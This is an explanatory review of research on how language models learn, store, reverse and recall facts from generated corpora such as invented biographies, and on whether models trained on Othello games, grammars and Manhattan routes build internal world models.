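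The benefit of including celebrities depends on the form of the text. It was smaller when the order was shuffled in the celebrities' biographies but fixed in everyone else's, or when only the other people's biographies used full names in every sentence. Replacing the celebrities with a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles improved the model's English but did little for its answers about people. Wikipedia contains many biographies, so the model needed something more specific than varied writing about people.

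Allen-Zhu and Li take the celebrity result as strong evidence that the same thing happens in real training data. They may be right, but their data had as many celebrities as other people, and every biography covered the same six attributes. A more realistic test would have only a thousand celebrities and biographies that differ in what they cover.

### Doing something with a fact

Extracting a fact is only a basic test of knowledge. Anyone who knows that Anya was born in October can also say whether that is an even-numbered month, or whether she was born later in the year than someone born in September. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can use facts in this way. They started from the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, which gives birth dates with nearly 100 percent accuracy and majors with 98 percent, so that any failure would come from using the fact,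 not recalling it.

A model can have trouble retrieving part of a fact it has memorized. For example, it may give a full birth date correctly but be unable to give the year alone, because the biographies always state the month and day first.

For the harder tasks, they fine-tuned the model on questions about up to 50,000 people and tested it on the other 50,000. Some questions were about birth months. Others were about an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 that they gave each of the 100 majors. The model had to answer immediately in one condition and write down the fact, such as "October", before answering in the other, a practice known as *chain of thought*. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on 50,000 people.

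| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the major's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is A's major luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

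The model scores at least 98 percent when it writes the fact down first, so it can clearly learn both the facts and the rules. Without that step, it does little better than guessing on every question about majors. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a table 50 times as large and a bigger model, and 2.5 million training examples still weren't enough for the model to compare the majors.

In the paper, the model's accuracy on the month questions rises from about 60 percent with 2,500 training examples to 95 percent with 50,000, although Allen-Zhu and Li's conference slides give 50 percent for even and odd months without written steps, which is the same as guessing. Even the paper's figures show remarkably slow learning for a task that only involves sorting 12 months into two groups. A model that could look up the month internally and then apply the rule would need a few dozen examples, so the 95 percent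 probably reflects a good deal of brute-force learning.

Practice with written steps doesn't carry over to direct answers, either. The models in the last column wrote the fact down in half of their training examples. When they answered directly, they scored 97.5 percent on whether a month is even, slightly better than the models without such practice, and 55.0 percent on which major is luckier.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on about 5,000 people with Wikipedia biographies. It could give their birth dates 99 percent of the time. When asked directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right in 71.1 percent of cases for people born between 1900 and 1950, and in 52.3 percent for those born between 1900 and 1910. When it stated the dates first, it could answer correctly. These tests date from 2023, with some spot checks in May 2024, and have little bearing on newer models that write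 out their reasoning before they answer. The problem is specific to facts from training. GPT-4 could easily tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum down when the numbers were in the prompt.

### From the fact back to the name

In the last task in Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li reversed the question, giving the model a person's attributes and asking for the name. In the easiest version, the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Accuracy on people outside the fine-tuning set was close to zero. It stayed there when the researchers rewrote and shuffled the biographies, put the full name at the start of every sentence, or mixed the questions into pretraining.

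The only change to the biographies that made a difference was putting some of the attributes before the name. A biography might begin "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and give the name at the end. The task is then no longer really a reverse search, since the corpus already gives the facts in the order of the question.

In the same month, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, described the same failure in models already trained on the web. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and paired them at random. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. For 30 of these people, every paraphrase put the name before the description, and for another 30, every paraphrase put the description first. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences and asked questions in both directions.

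| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50 percent is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

A model might answer wrongly despite having partly learned a fact, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities it gave to different names. After the description, the correct name was no more likely than a random name from the same set. They also added a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, to teach the model that facts can be reversed, but this didn't help. The failure disappears when the statement is in the prompt, where GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" from "A is B".

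The two studies make up for each other's main weakness. Berglund and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, because pretraining would have cost too much, and a model might treat a fact it learns late differently from one it has seen from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch, but their models had seen only biographies that begin with a name, so one could object that they never had the chance to learn that statements can be turned around. The GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues used had read plenty of ordinary English, in which people do this all the time. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the result holds regardless of model size, but their largest models are only about five times the size of the smallest. Berglund and colleagues got the same result with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

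Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation that fits how training works. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the film's title more likely after her name. The model never has to predict her name from the title in that sentence, so gradient descent has no reason to make her name more likely after the title.

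This also shows why rewording helps a model get from Anya's name to her employer, but not from her employer to her name. The reworded biographies vary how and where the employer is mentioned, but they still give the name first, and normal questions supply the name. Even fifty more biographies of that kind would give the model no more practice at getting from the employer to Anya.

The effect is harder to establish for facts on the web. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named one 79 percent of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity 33 percent of the time, even though any one success in ten attempts counted as correct. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked for her son. Far more pages are presumably about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and the 33 percent may be the cases where the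 web has the fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data, and they call their conclusion tentative.

Several groups have tried to remove the reversal curse by changing how models train. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) train models on every text twice, once normally and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. They report much better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training achieves with the same amount of computation. They also argue that more web data alone won't be enough, because most facts are rare and will appear in only one order.

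*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama scored 0. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. These results count against Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that language models can't search in reverse, "period", and that a model like BERT wouldn't help. The two papers' results don't strictly conflict, because Allen-Zhu and Li's BERT-style model was small and trained only on biographies, while GLM was pretrained on web-scale data. But the curse looks like a consequence of predicting text from left to right, and a different training method can reduce it.

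### Do the results hold up in other models?

The biography corpus has become something of a standard tool. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts it to study how learning progresses, partly because no fact in the corpus follows from any other, so a correct answer can't come from reasoning. In the original version, the city of work is an exception. The paper also treats varied wording as necessary and builds it into the data.

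In March 2026, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a conference paper that has not been peer reviewed. They repeated part of the experiment with a model that had already trained on the web. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on one fixed-order biography for each of 10,000 invented people, and then on questions about half of them. The model correctly answered 35.9 percent of questions about the other half. When they mixed the biographies and questions in training, it answered 74.7 percent correctly. With Pythia, another family of openly available models, the figures were 10.5 and 48.9 percent.

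The gap between the two training methods is therefore not limited to tiny models trained only on synthetic data, although it is much smaller in this experiment than in Allen-Zhu and Li's (9.7 versus 86.6 percent). Zhang and colleagues gave each person only one biography, so their experiment doesn't test whether rewording the biographies closes the gap.

Their results for individual attributes also fit the stepping-stone idea. When the questions came in a separate stage, Llama's accuracy fell steadily the later a fact appeared in the biography.

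| Attribute, in order of appearance | Questions in a separate stage | Questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

The rise at the end is probably an effect of guessing, because there are only eight blood types.

Zhang and colleagues then used probes to compare the model's activations on biographies and on questions. When the model was trained in separate stages, the activations before a person's job in a full biography differed a lot from those in the question about the job. Most of the difference disappeared when they cut the biography down to the name and the one sentence about the job. The text that normally comes between the name and the fact is therefore more of a problem than the change from statements to questions.

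Llama 3.2 was trained on many real biographies, in many orders and styles. If the celebrity effect carried over fully from the web to invented people, we would expect it to score much higher than 35.9 percent. Timing may partly explain the low score, since Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their celebrities in with the other people from the beginning, while Llama finished its web training before it was trained on any of the invented people. Llama also saw each biography far fewer times. But the low score is still consistent with their finding that books and Wikipedia were a poor substitute for celebrities whose biographies had the same form as everyone else's.

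## How often, in what order and for how long facts are seen

In most of their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li measured what a model knew at the end of training. With a generated corpus, researchers can also find out when a model learns a fact, by comparing its predictions with the table at any training step. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

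Their standard model has 44 million parameters and trains on 64,000 invented people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, or an average of 32 biographies per person. The generator writes a new biography every time, shuffling the sentences and using the person's full name in every sentence. For each person, it holds back 5 of the 25 templates per attribute, so the researchers can test the model on sentences about that person that were not in its training data.

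Zucchet and colleagues wrote every template so that the name and the kind of attribute come before the value. The loss on the value then shows directly whether the model has learned the fact. They did this because fine-tuning on questions at dozens of points during training would have taken too much computation. Their baseline is the loss of an ideal guesser that uses how common each value is but has no information about any particular person.

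### A plateau before the first fact

The model first learns very quickly which values exist and how common they are, at which point it matches the ideal guesser. Its loss then plateaus for a long stretch of training, with accuracy close to zero. Finally, the loss starts to fall again as the model learns who was born where.

The length of the plateau is nearly proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three stages with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to 400 million parameters, and with a different kind of network. Most of these checks were run only once, but five runs of the main experiment gave very similar results.

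One possible statistical reason for the plateau is that a model needs several biographies of Anya to learn that Princeton is associated with her in particular, and in a larger population those biographies are further apart. Zucchet and colleagues also found a cause in the network's *attention*, which moves information between positions in the text. When the model is about to predict an employer, attention determines how much the prediction depends on the name and how much on words such as "works for".

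They saved copies of one model at various points in training. They then trained a new model from scratch but made it use the attention weights of a saved copy. With weights from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. With weights from steps 500 and 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained ones. The likely explanation is that early in training the model attends mostly to the words that announce the kind of value, which is enough for guessing. A wrong employer then leads gradient descent to adjust the processing of those words instead of the name. Attention to the name rises during the plateau, and once it is high enough the facts follow. (This last observation is only a correlation, as Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge.)

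*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found a plateau, regardless of how many rewordings of each biography the corpus contained. During the plateau, the model had already learned the template words, but its knowledge of the names had only just begun to change. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the model makes a good deal of progress, because an answer counts as correct only when the model has learned every token the answer needs.

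It's less clear what the stages look like when biographies are a small part of the text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trains small models on ordinary text mixed with generated comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. The models first use a shortcut that depends on how frequent the countries are, then one that depends on their position, and finally the correct method. The frequency stage peaks at step 200 and is over by step 1,000 whatever the share of generated text, but the position stage shrinks as that share grows and disappears at 1 percent. A model trained on only one task may therefore skip a stage that a model trained on mixed text goes through.

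### Uneven exposure and a warm-up

So far everyone in the corpus was equally common. To make exposure uneven, Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the frequency of the person at rank *i* proportional to 1/*i*^α. An α of 0 makes everyone equally common, and an α of 1 gives Zipf's law, which is very uneven. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. In the standard run, an α of 0.7 would give the most common person about 23,000 biographies and the rarest about 10.

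Presumably the model learns to attend to names from the people who appear often, which Zucchet and colleagues offer as a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. But an uneven distribution leaves the model few biographies from which to learn facts about the rare people, so an even one works better once the plateau is over. The best α therefore depends on how much of the training the plateau takes up, and is higher for a large population or a short run.

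A researcher can get both benefits by changing the distribution partway through training. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a small group first and then on the whole population of 128,000 people, and it reached 94.92 percent accuracy. To check whether this result came only from training on fewer people, they trained another model on just 83,000. Its accuracy on those people was 97.72 percent, but that is equivalent to only 63.26 percent across all 128,000.

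The best settings for this *warm-up* lay at the edge of the range they tried, so better ones may exist. The schedule would be hard to copy with web text, which has no list of people to train on first. Zucchet and colleagues suggest using synthetic data early in pretraining instead, since the model retains little of what it sees before the plateau ends.

Frequency also looks more decisive in the biographies than it is in ordinary training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it learned and forgot facts throughout training, with the largest share of facts learned in the last interval. A fact's frequency didn't fully explain whether the model learned or forgot it. The paper suggests that when a fact first appears and how the text refers to the person or thing may also matter.

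### What new people do to old facts

A model given a name it has never seen should fall back on the common values. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether a model does this, using 16,000 people who weren't in the corpus. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn facts about the people in the corpus, it also started giving confident wrong answers about the others, and its loss on them rose above the ideal guesser's. It was still less confident about them than about people in the corpus, so a researcher could use its confidence to detect some of the wrong answers.

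When fine-tuning on new people begins, the model gives these wrong answers about them. In the first few hundred steps, accuracy on the original 64,000 people fell sharply, while the model learned very little about the new ones. Accuracy fell further when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop.

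The attention weights barely changed throughout, so Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the forgetting happens in the *feed-forward layers*. These layers process each position separately, and earlier research had identified them as a store of facts. To test their hypothesis, they trained a network with 256 hidden units and no attention on 8,192 arbitrary pairs, then added new pairs. The network showed the same rapid forgetting.

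The damage seems specific to new names. In another run, most people appeared rarely in the original corpus, and the model recalled about half of the facts about them. Fine-tuning on these people raised this share to nearly 70 percent without the sudden loss.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of existing models on new documents and also found that earlier exposure matters. The models briefly learned updated facts about frequently mentioned entities and then lost them, and they learned hardly anything about rare ones. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for 100 passes, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, but perplexity on the documents never went back up, so tracking perplexity alone would not have revealed the collapse.

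### Two bits per parameter

A model might also fail to learn a fact because it has no room left. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, measures this capacity in bits, using a corpus of biographies. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
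|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

For 100,000 people, the attributes contain about 4.8 million bits. The generator picks 100,000 names from 160 million possible ones, which adds 10.6 bits per person and brings the total to 5.8 million.

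The *capacity ratio* is the number of bits a model has stored divided by its number of parameters:

R = *N* × [log₂(*N*₀ / e^*p*₁) + log₂(*S*₀ / e^*p*₂)] / *P*

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names, *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and *P* the number of parameters. The model's average loss is *p*₁ on a whole name and *p*₂ on all of a person's attributes together. Each person contributes the full 47.59 bits if the model assigns probability 1 to every correct attribute, which makes *p*₂ zero, while the attributes contribute no bits if it assigns equal probability to every combination, which makes *p*₂ the logarithm of *S*₀.

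Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures and up to 20 million people, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. One run on 10 million people took eight and a half days on 64 high-end chips.

The model in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier biography experiments has 124 million parameters, or 88 million without the vocabulary entries that the corpus never uses. At 2 bits each, the 88 million could hold 176 million bits, about 30 times what the corpus contains. The model that answered only 9.7 percent of the questions therefore had more than enough capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li advise allowing one parameter for every 1.8 bits, by which 3.2 million parameters would have been enough.

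A model needs 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach its full storage capacity, but it can learn a fact from far fewer if it has capacity to spare. Zucchet and colleagues' model learned almost all the attributes of 83,000 people from roughly 25 biographies each, assuming the run had the usual length. Those attributes come to about 59 bits per person, so the model had stored only a tenth of a bit per parameter.

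The capacity ratio was slightly lower with a single fixed biography per person than with several reworded ones, so the rewording that makes facts usable doesn't use extra capacity.

Reducing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 8 bits after training made no difference, while 4 bits cut the ratio to 0.7. Removing all the feed-forward layers made no difference to capacity with 1,000 exposures, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 with 100. Evidently, attention layers can store facts too. The forgetting in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments therefore shows where their model stored facts, but other models may store them elsewhere.

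Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. They extrapolated the 14 billion figure from models with less than a tenth as many parameters. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is much rougher than anything in the biography experiments. It relies on an estimate that these texts have about 20.5 billion words and a belief that they contain fewer than 14 billion bits.

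### Low-value text and source labels

Web text also contains much that isn't worth remembering, such as the serial numbers of random products. Allen-Zhu and Li simulated this with a corpus in which one eighth of the tokens came from biographies of the people they wanted the model to know. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model would see most of them at most once. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long.

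With junk in the corpus, the model stored about 20 times less about the people in the useful data than it did without junk. More exposures helped, but the capacity ratio was still three times lower with 300 exposures, and 1.3 times lower with 1,000, than with 100 exposures in a clean corpus.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article. With 100 exposures, the loss of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures the model did as well as with 100 in a clean corpus. Nothing in the corpus explained what the token meant. The model had to find out during training that names after the token come up again, and names without it don't. (Labeling all the junk with its own token works too, but real junk comes from too many sources for that.)

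The label in this experiment marks text whose facts recur. It doesn't indicate whether they are true, and every biography in the corpus was consistent with the table, so the experiment can't show whether a model would also learn to discount the unreliable Gazette.

The junk does harm only when it is varied. When Allen-Zhu and Li used junk about only 1,000 people, so the same facts kept recurring, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. Real web text probably lies between these extremes, with some facts on millions of pages and others on only one, so the factor of 20 is best read as a bad case.

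### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider what a model does with facts that appear once. They derive a lower limit on how often a model will invent statements, under assumptions that make its task easier than it is in practice:

- Every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is an independent draw from a source that never changes.
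- The facts are arbitrary, like who had what for lunch last Tuesday, so the facts in the corpus give no clue about the others. In the simplest version, all statements that aren't in the corpus are equally likely to be true.
- Far more of the possible statements are false than true.
- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

Suppose that 20 percent of the training documents state a fact that no other document states. By a statistical rule called the Good-Turing estimate, about 20 percent of new documents from the same source will state facts that aren't in the corpus. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the real frequencies, so a calibrated model must assign about 20 percent of its total probability to statements that aren't in the corpus. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so it will generate a false statement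 about 20 percent of the time.

Written out, the bound holds for at least 99 percent of training sets:

invented share ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√*n*

The share seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents, *n*. The third term is tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the last term is tiny when the corpus is large.

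In a small corpus, however, the last term can make the bound negative. The 1,000-person corpus in the first section has 36,856 documents, and 336 of the people appear in only one. Even if one treats each person's two attributes as one fact and ignores that the exposures weren't drawn at random, the share seen once is 0.9 percent, while 7/√*n* is 3.6 percent, so the bound rules nothing out. With a million documents, half of them about people who appear only once, the last term would be 0.7 percent, and a perfectly calibrated model would have to invent nearly half of what it writes.

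A generated corpus is well suited to testing this because the ground truth shows which facts appear exactly once. Calibration is hard to measure in ordinary text, where a fact can be worded in many ways, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that experiments may be easier in synthetic settings where each fact has a standard form. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports controlled simulations of this kind, in which researchers can set the share of facts seen once and measure calibration. It also reports that deliberately miscalibrating the model, so that it gives more probability to facts it has learned well, reduced the number of invented facts.

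Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination isn't inevitable. Developers already reduce it by training models further after pretraining, though this makes the models somewhat less calibrated. There is also no such lower bound for arithmetic or for facts that appear several times. Since most publications appear in many places, the bound doesn't explain why models have invented so many references. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

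The bound also doesn't explain the confident wrong answers about strangers in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. It applies to a model that invents things because it's calibrated, but theirs was overconfident. A calibrated model would have done no worse than the ideal guesser, but it would still have gotten nearly every stranger's birthplace wrong, because there were 800 cities to choose from and no biographies in which anyone says "I don't know".

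Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat invented answers as mistakes in telling true statements from false ones. According to a summary on the data science site KDnuggets (*Why Do Language Models Hallucinate?*), if 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The paper also gives a reason why the problem outlasts pretraining: most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores higher if it guesses.

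### Repeating documents word for word

Repeating documents gives a model more exposure to facts it would otherwise see once, but exact repetition makes it worse at predicting other text, by an amount that depends on how the repeats are distributed. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured this with ordinary text instead of a generated corpus. They used FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, an already deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and controlled only which documents were repeated and how often. Because they had no list of the facts in these pages, they measured loss on other web pages rather than knowledge.

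In every run, 90 percent of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10 percent came from a separate pool of documents that appeared *R* times each. Since the total was fixed, a higher *R* meant a smaller pool. A run could repeat 1 percent of the corpus 10 times, for instance, or 0.01 percent of it 1,000 times. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and *R* went up to 20,000.

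The loss on about 150 million tokens of held-out text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. At its peak, it was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than in a run without repeats, depending on the model and the length of training. The smallest model had its highest loss with a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, and the largest with 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times.

An increase of a few percent matters because, at this stage of training, it takes a lot of computation to lower the loss that much. To express the damage in terms of computation, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the runs without repeats and read off how much computation would have given the same loss. The worst case was equivalent to wasting about 33 percent of the computation for the largest model and about 19 percent for the smallest. They fitted the curve's three adjustable numbers to only six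 runs, and ran each combination of settings once. They trust the shape of the result more than the exact percentages.

A simple linear regression with duplicated examples gives the same hump, so the effect probably isn't specific to language models. With few repeats, the extra copies have little influence. With very many, the pool is so small that the model can memorize it without much harm to the rest of what it learns. In between, the pool has a lot of influence and is too large to memorize without that harm. This explanation also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that endless biographies of the same 1,000 people did no damage, although those biographies were reworded, not repeated exactly.

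Larger models perform worst at fewer repeats, and that number is roughly inversely proportional to model size. If that continued, a model with about 60 billion parameters would perform worst when each document appeared only once, which makes no sense. Chudnovsky and colleagues accept that the formula must fail at some point and don't offer it as an exact prediction for very large models. They tested only one share of repeated text. Earlier work they cite repeated the entire corpus instead and found that up to about four passes did almost no harm.

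## Corpora generated by games, grammars and graphs

Most facts in a table of invented people are independent of one another, so a model has to memorize each one. In a *rule-governed world*, nearly all of the text depends on a *hidden state* that the text never mentions, such as the position of the discs on a game board. The generator applies rules that determine which moves are possible and how each move changes the state, but it writes down only the moves, and the model trains on those. Because the generator tracks the state at every step, a researcher can check whether the model's activations also encode it.

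Researchers often use the term *world model* for an internal record of the state and of the rules that change it. A model without one could still get most moves right by using shortcuts, such as repeating moves that are common at that point in a game. Much of the research on these corpora tries to tell the two apart. (Other groups have used rule-governed text to study misalignment in an invented world of domains and tasks, or to train models on abstract sequences before they see any language.)

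### An Othello board that never appears in the text

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color.

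A game in the corpus is a list of squares, such as "C5 C6 D6 E6", with no record of who moved or which discs changed color. D5 is one of the four central squares that start with a disc, so nobody ever plays there and it isn't in the model's vocabulary of 60 squares. Yet in the first three moves of this example, the disc on D5 turns from white to black, back to white, and then to black again. A model that doesn't track such changes can't reliably identify legal moves.

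Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. Their model has eight layers and a width of 512, or about 25 million parameters. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they retrained the model without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on the full range of games rose only to 0.02 percent.

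They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Small neural network probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent when applied to an untrained model. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20 percent.

The linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had labeled the discs by color. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75 to 99.6 percent. A disc's color depends on both this label and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two because it only computes a weighted sum. A failed probe may therefore mean only that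 the researcher chose the wrong description of the state.

A probe can detect information that the network may not use, so Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other color, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves. Predictions that ignored the edit would have averaged 2.68 errors. The edits worked equally well for positions that can't occur in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

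The network's internal representation of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves by the end of a game, so the network may be able to predict legal moves without the complete board. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

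Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. GPT-2 trained from scratch had an error rate of 49.2 percent with 2,000 games and 10.4 percent with 2 million. Starting from a model already trained on language often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between about 3 and 6 percent even with the full set. Independent errors on the two moves would give a rate of at most 0.2 percent, and a legal second move requires no strategy, so it isn't clear where the additional errors come from.

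### A language with three symbols

In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used context-free grammars, in which the hidden state is a tree. The generator replaces a root symbol with two or three others, then replaces each of those in turn, for six rounds, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 are left. One string of about 350 digits begins 332213123312113123211322.

Recovering the tree is hard because the digits are ambiguous. In one grammar, the hidden symbols 8 and 9 can become 331 and 33 respectively, so the digits 331 may be a complete phrase or one phrase followed by the start of the next. The surrounding digits may not be enough to tell which. Allen-Zhu and Li think that a person who knew the rules might still need half an hour and some scratch paper to check one string. They decided against a grammar derived from English because its sentences were too short and a network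 with about 100,000 parameters could learn it.

The main model has 86 million parameters and trained on 4.9 billion tokens, with no string used twice. In one test, it received the first 50 digits of a new string and had to generate the rest. Most of its completions obeyed every rule. The hardest grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, far too many to memorize, and a random string of digits is almost certain to break its rules. The original GPT-2 design did worse on the harder grammars than versions that represent how far apart two tokens are.

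Allen-Zhu and Li then probed for the hidden symbols above each digit, at five levels of the tree. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 93 to 100 percent accurate for a model with one of these newer designs, compared with 45 to 71 percent for an untrained network. Information about a phrase was concentrated at the position where it ends. Attention at the end of one phrase also favored the ends of neighboring phrases.

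A standard parsing algorithm, which joins adjacent short phrases into longer ones, would need the same information in the same places. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network largely imitates this algorithm. Their evidence is less direct than the Othello evidence because it rests on similarities between the network and the algorithm, without edits that predictably change the output.

They also made the language slightly more natural by replacing each digit with a random word from a list, much as many different nouns can fill the same place in a sentence. The lists contained 300 words in total, and some words appeared on more than one list. The network's internal vectors were similar for words from the same list, so it had learned the word classes as well as the grammar.

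Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on some faulty strings made models better at continuing damaged ones. To test this, they took correct 50-digit openings and replaced each digit with a random one 15 percent of the time. A model trained only on correct strings produced a continuation that fitted the original opening about 30 percent of the time. Models trained on some faulty strings did so 60 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the type of error. Errors in a tenth of the training strings were enough to produce the improvement.

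These better results depend on generating text at a low temperature. At the normal temperature, models trained on some faulty strings continued correct openings correctly, but always made further mistakes after openings that contained errors. In their training data, errors appeared in strings that had other errors, so an error in the opening was good evidence that more would follow. The models had learned to write both correct and faulty text, and to choose between them based on the opening.

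### Valid turns on an impossible map

A model can nearly always choose a valid next token and still have no record of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a valid move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

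Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every valid sequence. A model that gets the next tokens almost right may not be close to recovering the rules, because two states can allow the same moves for many steps before they differ. A test of only the next token can't detect whether the model has confused two such states.

They therefore propose tests that look further ahead. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are valid after only one of them.

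Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each string consists of the start, the destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker, so "v1 v2 E end" is a trip one block east. The hidden state is the current intersection and the destination. They made separate corpora from shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. The model trained on the first corpus has 89 million parameters, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

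| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turn | Location found by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 31 million | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 91 million | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

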